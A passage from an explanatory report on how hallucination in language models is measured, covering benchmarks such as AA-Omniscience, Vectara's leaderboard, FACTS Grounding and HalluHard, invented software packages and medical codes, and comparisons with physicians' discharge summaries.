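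A paralegal who can find any court rule by hand in ten minutes saves ten minutes when a model answers correctly and nothing when it abstains. If noticing and fixing a wrong answer takes 20 minutes on average, Fable 5.2 saves more time than Carbon. If wrong answers sometimes lead to a missed filing deadline, the average loss per wrong answer is probably far more than 30 minutes, and Carbon is better. Someone settling an argument about football would usually be better off with Fable 5.2.

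This comparison has two limits. The questions are unusually hard, and on easier ones Fable 5.2 might lose very little safety in exchange for its extra knowledge. The models also weren't told the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that stating the scoring rule can change how often a model abstains, so Fable 5.2 might do better at high penalties if users told it that mistakes would be heavily penalized.

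The choice of measure also matters to developers. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, and the share of non-correct replies that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered a further 1% of the questions, all of them ones on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the Intelligence Index, but its conditional rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its overall score would fall slightly even though it gave more correct answers and no additional wrong ones.

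### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

AA-Omniscience consists of questions chosen for their difficulty, each asked once, so it can't show how often models fail at things anyone can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measure this with 544 easy prompts. One shows a photo of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, grouped the prompts into families of four closely related tasks and gave each prompt to the models several times.

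Asking each question several times distinguishes two kinds of failure that look identical in an average. A model with 97% accuracy might always get the same 3% of questions wrong, or it might get any given question wrong 3% of the time. In the second case, the chance that it answers a given question correctly four times in a row is 0.97^4, or about 89%.

The top five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family of variants when one success in several attempts was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Most of their errors were therefore lapses on tasks they could do. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and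 Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Some weaker models scored far lower under the strict rule, and the lowest published score was 18.6%.

Errors that appear in only some of a model's answers to a question are easier to catch than errors it repeats every time, because a user or the product can submit the question twice and treat different answers as a warning. Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check of this kind.

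A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly produce lower failure rates than these. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to an ordinary person, inspired by mistakes people had shared on social media.

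The exam is also a limited measure of hallucination from memory. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photo makes a false statement, but neither better knowledge of the world nor a web search would prevent the error.

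## Tests of summaries against a source document

People often give a chatbot a contract, a medical record or some search results and want an answer that relies only on that text. Faithfulness tests measure how often models make claims the text doesn't support. A model summarizes a document, and a detector, usually another model, checks the summary against it. The best-known test is a leaderboard that Vectara has run since November 2023. Vectara sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, and software that answers questions from clients' documents, so it has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about the problem.

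### The original short articles

For the first edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara asked 12 models to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the facts in each. Some models refused some documents, so Vectara counted only the 831 that every model summarized. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the articles' median length as about 217 words.

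Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares a summary with its article and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, the whole summary counts as a hallucination, so the leaderboard's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

In the November 2023 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.0%. Anthropic's Claude 2 had a rate of 8.5%, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, 27.2%. In the August 2025 edition, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group had the lowest rate, 0.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, and one of Vectara's own models came fifth, with 0.9%.

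About half of the drop from 3.0% to 0.6% came from Vectara's replacement of its detector, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1. Between the two editions, GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. GPT-4's summaries averaged 81.1 words in both editions, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same text. Claude 2's summaries also kept the same average length, but its rate rose from 8.5% to 17.4%.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of an error that the older detector, HHEM-1.0, missed. A summary of an article about the film *Boyhood* named the film's director and writers, though the article didn't. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, close to a perfect score, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

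The fall from GPT-4's 1.8% to 0.6% is a fairer comparison because both rates come from the newer detector and the same articles, but they represent only about 15 and 5 of the 831 summaries. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 summaries, which is only slightly better than GPT-4, released two years earlier.

### The longer articles of late 2025

In late 2025, Vectara introduced a new set of 7,731 articles for its test. The leading models' scores on the old set had become so similar that the test could hardly separate them. The new articles are as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) and cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a manual on how a processor starts up. The instructions now also forbid models from inferring anything and limit each summary to a fifth of the article's length.

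The first results were much higher than on the old set, but not for every model.

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | above 10% |

Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on the new set, while Google's newly released and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5's rate at least doubled, whichever setting is the right comparison. A law that capped this rate at 5% would have allowed GPT-5 in August 2025 and banned it by the end of the year, even if the model had not changed.

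Vectara found higher rates on longer and more complex articles, which explains some of the increase. But all the models summarized the same articles, so difficulty alone can't explain why Flash-Lite's rate barely changed. The new instructions may have affected some models more than others. The detector has changed again, and by May 2026 the leaderboard used HHEM-2.3, according to dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project.

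A longer summary has more places to go wrong, so a higher rate on long articles also doesn't mean that each statement is less reliable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, split summaries of 1,800 conversations into individual claims. The conversations supported 98.2% of GPT-5's claims about meetings, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, but only 93.1% of its claims about everyday chats, which averaged about 200.

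Across all the conversations, 96.4% of the claims in GPT-5's summaries were supported. Summaries in the study contained about 22 claims on average. If errors were independent, 55% of GPT-5's summaries of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim.

### Why some reasoning models do worse

Many of the models with high rates on the new set are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Vectara had noticed this pattern in early 2025, when it compared four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table also gives each model's average summary length from the August 2025 leaderboard.

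| Direct model → reasoning model | Hallucination rate | Average summary length in words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 88 → 77 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 78 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 1.3% → 1.8% | 60 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 3.0% → 16.1% | 68 → 202 |

Longer summaries may account for much of the increase in the Qwen pair, but R1 had a far higher rate than V3 even though its summaries were shorter.

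Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes an experiment that suggests reasoning itself is not the cause. The company gave R1's written reasoning to V3 and asked V3 to write the summaries. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. GPT-5 also had a lower rate on the old set with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

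*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports the opposite for GPT-4.1. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its average faithfulness score from 72 to 61 across eight sets of texts. However, the score rose from 41 to 94 on one set and fell from 56 to 7 on another. The scores came from AlignScore, an automatic detector that Tamber and colleagues found less accurate than HHEM-2.1. I put more weight on Vectara's experiment, though it covers only one pair of models.

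Vectara's preferred explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding facts that are true but absent from the article. In one article, police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary identified them as cannabis. Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign, meaning that a reader would accept or welcome the addition. That leaves 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3. The sample included only pairs in which HHEM flagged one summary, so it can't show how common benign or harmful hallucinations are overall.

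This would also explain why other detectors found a smaller gap. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, pairs of general-purpose language models judged the same summaries and found hallucination rates of 3% to 4% for R1 and 2% to 3% for V3. They also rated o1 as more faithful than GPT-4o, reversing HHEM's order. In the later human check, a language model with a simple prompt matched the human verdict on only 14% of R1's summaries, mainly because it missed benign additions, while HHEM matched it on 88%.

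Training probably also matters. Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara told Semafor (*DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*) that developers who train a model to reason must take care to preserve its other abilities. He thought DeepSeek had done this less well than its rivals and expected it to fix the problem soon. A later version of R1 had a rate of 7.7% on the old set, about half the original's.

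Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller penalty when they counted claims. The conversations supported 95.7% of R1's claims and 96.2% of V3's, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o were nearly tied on faithfulness. R1's summaries also included 72% of the key facts, compared with 60% for V3's. For many users, a fifth more of the key facts would be worth an increase of half a percentage point in unsupported claims. The trade is worse if the summary is evidence in a court case, where even a correct guess that the plants were cannabis could cause trouble.

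### How well detectors agree with people

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels on 750 summaries by ten models to test the detectors. Two or three annotators checked most summaries and marked each suspect passage as unwanted, benign or questionable. At first, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, they agreed fairly well on which summaries were faithful and which contained unwanted hallucinations, but much less on the cases in between.

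Bao and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. Random guessing gives 50%. HHEM-2.1 got 55%, and the best detector got 62%. These figures understate how well detectors do on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose articles whose summaries the detectors had disagreed about.

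Tamber and colleagues tested the free version of HHEM-2.1 on FaithBench and three other sets of human labels. When judging whole summaries, it averaged 66% balanced accuracy, compared with 77% for GPT-4o with the best prompt. Many of the researchers who worked on this study and FaithBench were at Vectara, which sells HHEM, so the evidence against HHEM comes largely from its own vendor.

Most detectors erred mainly by passing summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations. In 2025, HHEM flagged only about five of the best model's 831 summaries, so no more than about five could have been false alarms, but it could have missed many more with real errors. The true rates on the old set were therefore probably higher than the published ones.

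Tamber and colleagues built a better detector, FaithJudge, which prompts a language model to judge a summary by giving it other summaries of the same article that people have already labeled. Using OpenAI's o3-mini on FaithBench, it caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without the labeled examples, the same model's balanced accuracy was at most 69%. However, FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already labeled several summaries.

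Better detection also changes the ranking. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a random ranking would put about half of them in the wrong order. Compared with the human labels, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 pairs in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6. The human ranking depends on which hallucinations count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third if only unwanted ones counted, but came seventh if benign and questionable ones did too.

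### Google's FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test of faithfulness, which Google runs. The test began with 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to answer a question, summarize the document or rewrite it. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

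The response must also do what the user asked. If someone wants to know why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it is too vague, even if it is faithful to the source. Vectara's rate does not include this check, so a model can improve it by writing vague summaries.

Models tend to rate their own output more highly, so the original version averaged the verdicts of three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On a sample that people had labeled, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained unsupported claims.

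Google then updated the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 74%. GPT-5 passed about 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro about 69%, GPT-5.1 50% and o3 36%. Failures include unhelpful responses, so the failure rate is not a pure hallucination rate. The results also call for some caution because Google's models took three of the top four places on Google's own test.

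These results don't show that reasoning generally lowers scores. GPT-4.1, which answers directly, scored 46%, well below GPT-5 but above o3. Newer models weren't reliably better either, since GPT-5.1 scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5.

### Faithful summaries of false documents

Faithfulness tests measure how closely a summary follows its source, so a summary passes if it repeats a mistake in the article and fails if it corrects it. Vectara acknowledges that a program that copied sentences straight from the article would get a perfect score on its test.

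Vectara nevertheless calls its rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". The FACTS results give this claim little support. Claude 4.5 Opus was more faithful to documents than GPT-4.1, by 62% to 46%, but answered far fewer closed-book questions correctly. Vectara is more convincing when it argues that the rate is relevant to chatbots with web search, because they summarize the pages they find. Even then, a faithful summary of an outdated page gives the user a false answer.

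The tests are most useful when the source document is the authority. A hospital that buys software to summarize patient records mainly needs to know whether the summaries match the records. It could use a faithfulness rate almost directly if the test documents resembled its own records and people had checked the detector's accuracy on those documents.

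## Tests of long answers, citations and code

People often ask chatbots for long answers without supplying a document. A student who wants an overview of research on sleep may get several paragraphs containing dozens of factual statements, along with a list of references. Anyone checking the accuracy of such an answer must first find evidence to compare it with.

### Splitting an answer into claims

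FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks an answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her birthplace, her year of birth and the number of prizes. If the year is wrong, the answer still gets credit for the other two.

LongFact, a 2024 test by Wei, Yang and colleagues, comes with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses a language model to extract the claims from an answer and check each one with five Google searches, using the results of each search to write the next query. The model then labels the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

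Most later tests of long answers still use SAFE, according to Fan and colleagues, but it checks claims against only the snippets that Google displays, not the full pages. It can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. This limitation matters little for facts found in any encyclopedia but a good deal for technical ones.

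LongFact has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Its topics are well documented online, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong even without search. Earlier research found higher error rates for people and things without a Wikipedia page, so the rate on a specialist's questions could be higher than 1%.

Search also removes most errors on short questions when the answer is a single fact that many web pages state. GPT-5 got about half of SimpleQA right without search in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, but its thinking version gets 95.1% right with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest score a model could get by answering correctly.

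### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard (2026) to stay difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, which experts in each subject reviewed:

- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from a Stanford study of legal research tools. One asks whether a witness may testify that the defendant, the night before an alleged assault, spoke of leaving for a city 1,000 miles away.
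- **Research (250).** A language model wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30.
- **Medicine (250).** These draw on published clinical guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues them in England.
- **Coding (200).** Models write code in Python, R, Scala or Elixir. The grader looks for software packages, functions and settings that do not exist.

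Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three non-coding subjects and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 per subject.

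HalluHard argues that checking a fixed number of claims allows a fair comparison between models that write short replies and models that write long ones. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because a model that sticks to safe generalities would get a lower hallucination rate than one that answers in detail. HalluHard does not measure how much of the question a reply covers.

For each claim, the judge searches the web up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence. It opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, selects the relevant passages, and then decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim fails if either answer is no.

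Under this strict standard, a source must support the whole claim, and a legal citation fails if its year or page number is wrong. Some failures would therefore do a reader little harm. Admissions of uncertainty do not count as hallucinations, and neither do claims whose sources the judge cannot open for technical reasons.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labeling more than 120 claims from ten replies.

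| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source is real | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its three-point lead in the last column is about four claims, which could easily be chance. Its verdicts on support also differed from the students' for 12% of claims. If every difference were a false alarm, a reported rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of 18%. Errors of that size could explain a gap between 38% and 30%, but not one between 84% and 30%. All ten replies were about research, so the check provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy in law or medicine.

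### Results with and without web search

The table gives the hallucination rates of two leading models from late 2025, with and without search, and of the older GPT-5 Thinking.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
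| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60% to 30%, and no other model did better. But the effect of search varied widely by subject. In research and medicine, it cut Opus's rate by more than 50 percentage points. In law, it helped Opus much less and GPT-5.2 Thinking not at all. In coding, it halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate, while Opus's rose slightly. To judge whether search makes a product reliable, a buyer needs figures for the product's own field.

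These rates are far above the 1% on LongFact, mainly because HalluHard's questions require hard-to-find details and any claim its citation does not support is counted as a failure. The rates are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters a false claim, but they show that a model with a near-zero rate on familiar topics can fail on a large share of claims when a professional asks it for sources.

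The table also compares GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with GPT-5.2, released that December, on the same questions and with the same judge. The average fell by 11 points for the thinking version and by 13 points, from 71.8% to 58.8%, for the version that answers without thinking. Larger models also did better, with GPT-5's smallest version, nano, averaging 85.1% and the next size up 75.9%.

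### Invented sources and real sources that do not support the claim

A model can cite a paper that does not exist, or cite a real paper for something it does not contain. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second error, in which a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

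A reader can usually detect an invented source by searching for its title, but detecting a misdescribed one requires opening the source and sometimes reading all of it. The next table separates these two errors for research questions. Its middle column is the total minus the share of faulty references, since a claim fails if either the reference or the support is bad.

| Share of claims | Faulty reference | Correct reference that does not support the claim | Total |
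|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search eliminated most of both models' faulty references. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, however, the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them barely changed.

Fan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between the two models. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking more often cites research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models cannot open from a link. Claude more often cites encyclopedias and similar pages, which it can read. If this explanation is right, part of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier for the models to read. Those sources suit a student who wants an overview but are less useful to a researcher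 who needs the original paper.

A rule requiring developers to check whether cited sources exist would be easy to follow and enforce. On these questions, it would catch about an eighth of the failures of GPT-5.2 Thinking with search and about a quarter of Opus's. The remaining failures would look more trustworthy because every link would lead to a real document.

HalluHard also measures how often models get scholarly citations wrong. Models gave faulty references for 28% to 39% of claims when answering from memory, and for 6% to 7% when using search. These include real papers cited with a wrong author or date as well as invented papers. HalluHard's questions and grading are new, so comparing these figures with fabrication rates for the chatbots of 2023 can't show a trend.

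### Later turns, obscure subjects and extra reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first turn of a conversation to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, since each new reply takes the whole conversation as input. GPT-5.2 (without thinking) repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, or 20%, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%.

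Repeated references can therefore explain only part of the rise, at least for Opus. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail. Asking the same follow-up question in a fresh conversation would separate the two explanations. In coding, rates fell in later turns. Those conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing a particular function, which leaves fewer chances to invent functions.

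Hallucination rates seem to depend more on how obscure a topic is than on its subject area. An invented element appeared in 29% of GPT-5's coding replies in Python and 63% of those in Scala, which far fewer people use. Most other models also had their lowest rates in Python.

A separate experiment with 350 short questions compared obscure things with imaginary ones. Some questions asked about real works by little-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording for works that Fan and colleagues had made up. Models abstained more often on the imaginary works and gave more wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing about an imaginary painting but may contain traces of an obscure one, and that these traces make a model more likely to guess. This fits the theory that facts appearing only once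 or twice in the training text cause the most errors. A test built only from imaginary people and places would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

More reasoning did not consistently lower hallucination rates. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning and direct models averaged 77% and 76%. Models that reason more tend to write longer replies with more references, so a constant rate per claim can still mean more false claims per reply.

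### Legal research tools

The Stanford study that supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions tested products sold to lawyers. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives the study's results alongside those of an earlier study by the same research group, in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Invented cases had by then reached court filings, and sellers of legal research services were promoting retrieval-augmented generation as the cure. In this method, the product first looks up relevant documents in a legal database, then has a language model write an answer from them. Some sellers promised "hallucination-free" citations.

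The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended questions and registered them before the test. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or a fact wrong, or if it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support the description. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on more than 34%.

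The second study also tested GPT-4, and the legal products made fewer errors than it did on the same questions. This is good evidence that retrieval helped, though the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their rates, at least 58% in the first and 17% in the second, does not show how much legal databases reduced errors.

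Stanford HAI describes how errors survived retrieval:

- The search sometimes failed to find the right document. Law consists largely of judges' opinions accumulated over time, so there may be no single page that answers a question.
- A document could be on the right subject but no longer valid, or come from the wrong jurisdiction. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.
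- A model could accept a user's mistake. Ask Practical Law AI went along with a question that assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalized same-sex marriage, and added a false explanation of her reasons. She had joined the majority. The products generally handled such questions well, though.

The abortion example shows a limit of regulating citations alone. The overruled case exists and the product described it accurately, so the answer would pass a check of the citation and its content, but the client would still get the wrong advice.

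HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from this study, but it is not a retest. Its legal figures are rates per claim, while the Stanford researchers counted whole answers. HalluHard also adds follow-up questions, requires exact citations, and tests general models that search the open web, where many legal databases are closed to them. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a rate of 33% in law and GPT-5.2 Thinking 36%. These rates are close to Westlaw's figure from 2024, but the similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show a trend in legal research. The Stanford rates of 17% and 34% describe three products as they were in spring 2024.

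### Software packages

Programmers install packages, or bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes includes the name of a package that does not exist. An attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it.

A researcher has repeated an earlier study of invented software packages with the same prompts, so the results are much better evidence of change than those on law and references. The original study, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 pieces of code. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

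In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave almost 40,000 of the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half were questions that programmers had asked on the website Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. A package counted as invented only if two separate checks of the registry, repeated at least 12 hours apart, failed to find it, or if someone had registered it after the model named it.

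| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of replies with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 32% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five by the first measure and the best by the second. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package.

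The four commercial models in the table average 4.4%, compared with 5.2% in 2024, but this drop may not reflect better models. Churilov changed the checking rules between the first versions of his paper and the fourth, which appeared in November 2026, and that change alone lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier versions reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%.

The old rules had two main flaws. They compared names with a list of packages that was older than the models' replies, so they counted some new but real packages as invented. They also confused package names with the names used in code, which can differ in Python. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but imports it as "yaml".

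The original study probably had only the second problem, since its list was current at the time and Churilov reused its method of extracting names. A fairer comparison would therefore correct only the outdated list. With that correction, the counts in his paper give rates of roughly 4.5% to 5.9% for the five models and an average of about 5.3% for the commercial ones. That is practically the same as in 2024, so the apparent improvement seems to come from better checking.

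The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the strongest models of spring 2026 might have done better.

DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one of the five that anyone can download and run. Its 4.8% rate is far below the 21.7% average for open-source models in 2024, and no change in checking could explain so large a gap. The best open models have clearly caught up, but one leading model's result is little evidence that typical ones have, including the small models that many people run on their own computers.

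The kind of question matters as much as the choice of model. Across all five models, the share of invented packages was 2.3% to 3.1% for questions from Stack Overflow and 4.8% to 5.4% for questions written by a language model. Python now produces more invented packages than JavaScript for every model, a reversal since 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, which account for 2,699 of about 6,400 invented mentions, or 42%. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a package is real. A quick registry lookup would catch any name that nobody has registered. Churilov tested models without a lookup tool, and he notes that coding assistants with one might avoid the problem altogether.

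### Medical codes

Hospitals use a similar official list, SNOMED CT, which assigns a numeric code to each diagnosis, procedure and other clinical term. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models attached these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. It counted any code missing from the March 2025 US edition of the list as a hallucination.

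Between 11% and 19% of the codes that the models gave from memory were invalid. Some of these were outdated or belonged to another country's edition, so not all were invented. The rate depends on whether repeated codes are counted. With one form of the prompt, 11% of all the codes from Claude Opus 4.6 were invalid, but the share was 25% among its distinct codes, because it repeated valid codes more often than invalid ones.

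Born and colleagues then had software find the five entries in the official list closest to each phrase and let the model choose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each.

Choosing the right code remained difficult. In a test without retrieval, where the researchers told the model which phrases to code, 45% of Opus's codes matched the answer key, 14% did not exist and 41% were real codes for something else. Retrieval addresses the nonexistent codes but not necessarily the incorrect real ones. On a score for how well the coded text overlaps with the key, Opus's result rose only from 9% to 15% when it could choose from the list. KIRI, a much simpler dictionary-based program that never invents codes, scored 50%.

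The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product and used it to write much of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favors their own system. It may also make other systems look worse than they are, since a code that is only slightly too broad counts as wrong. The rate of invented codes avoids this problem because it depends only on the official list. A hospital could use that list to reject nonexistent codes automatically, but somebody would have to read the patient's record to find a real code attached to the wrong diagnosis.

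## How models compare with human experts

How much a model's error rate matters depends partly on how often people make mistakes at the same work. For example, a hospital that rejects a model's patient summaries over errors will go back to summaries written by its doctors, which also have errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the expert and the model do the same task with the same documents and similar tools, and the grader does not know who wrote which answer. The time available to the expert also affects the result, since a doctor at the end of a busy shift is easier to outperform than one with a free afternoon. Experts also need a reason to try, such as a real patient or a bonus for right answers. The grader should record how serious each error is, because one wrong dose usually matters more than five misspelled names.

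Human scores on AI benchmarks often measure something other than hallucination. The best known is probably the 65% accuracy of experts on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The experts had PhDs or were working toward them. Their 35% error rate is not a hallucination rate, because each question has four options and gives no credit for abstaining. An expert who knew 53% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would get about 65% right without believing any of the wrong answers.

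### Hospital summaries

A discharge summary records what happened in the hospital for the patient's next doctor. It suits a comparison between models and doctors because a model can write one from the hospital's notes, and a reviewer can check both the model's version and the doctor's against those notes.

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a new discharge summary for each. Two hospital physicians independently checked the model's summary and the physician's original for errors, without knowing which was which.

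| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 Turbo made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four fifths of the difference. The difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also have been true, since a doctor might have remembered something from the bedside that nobody wrote down.

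Williams and colleagues define "hallucination" more narrowly than most of the studies above and count inaccuracies separately. The notes don't support an inaccurate statement about a patient either, so a broader definition would include both categories. By that definition, GPT-4 Turbo made 1.16 unsupported statements per summary and the physicians made 0.96, so the model hallucinated about a fifth more.

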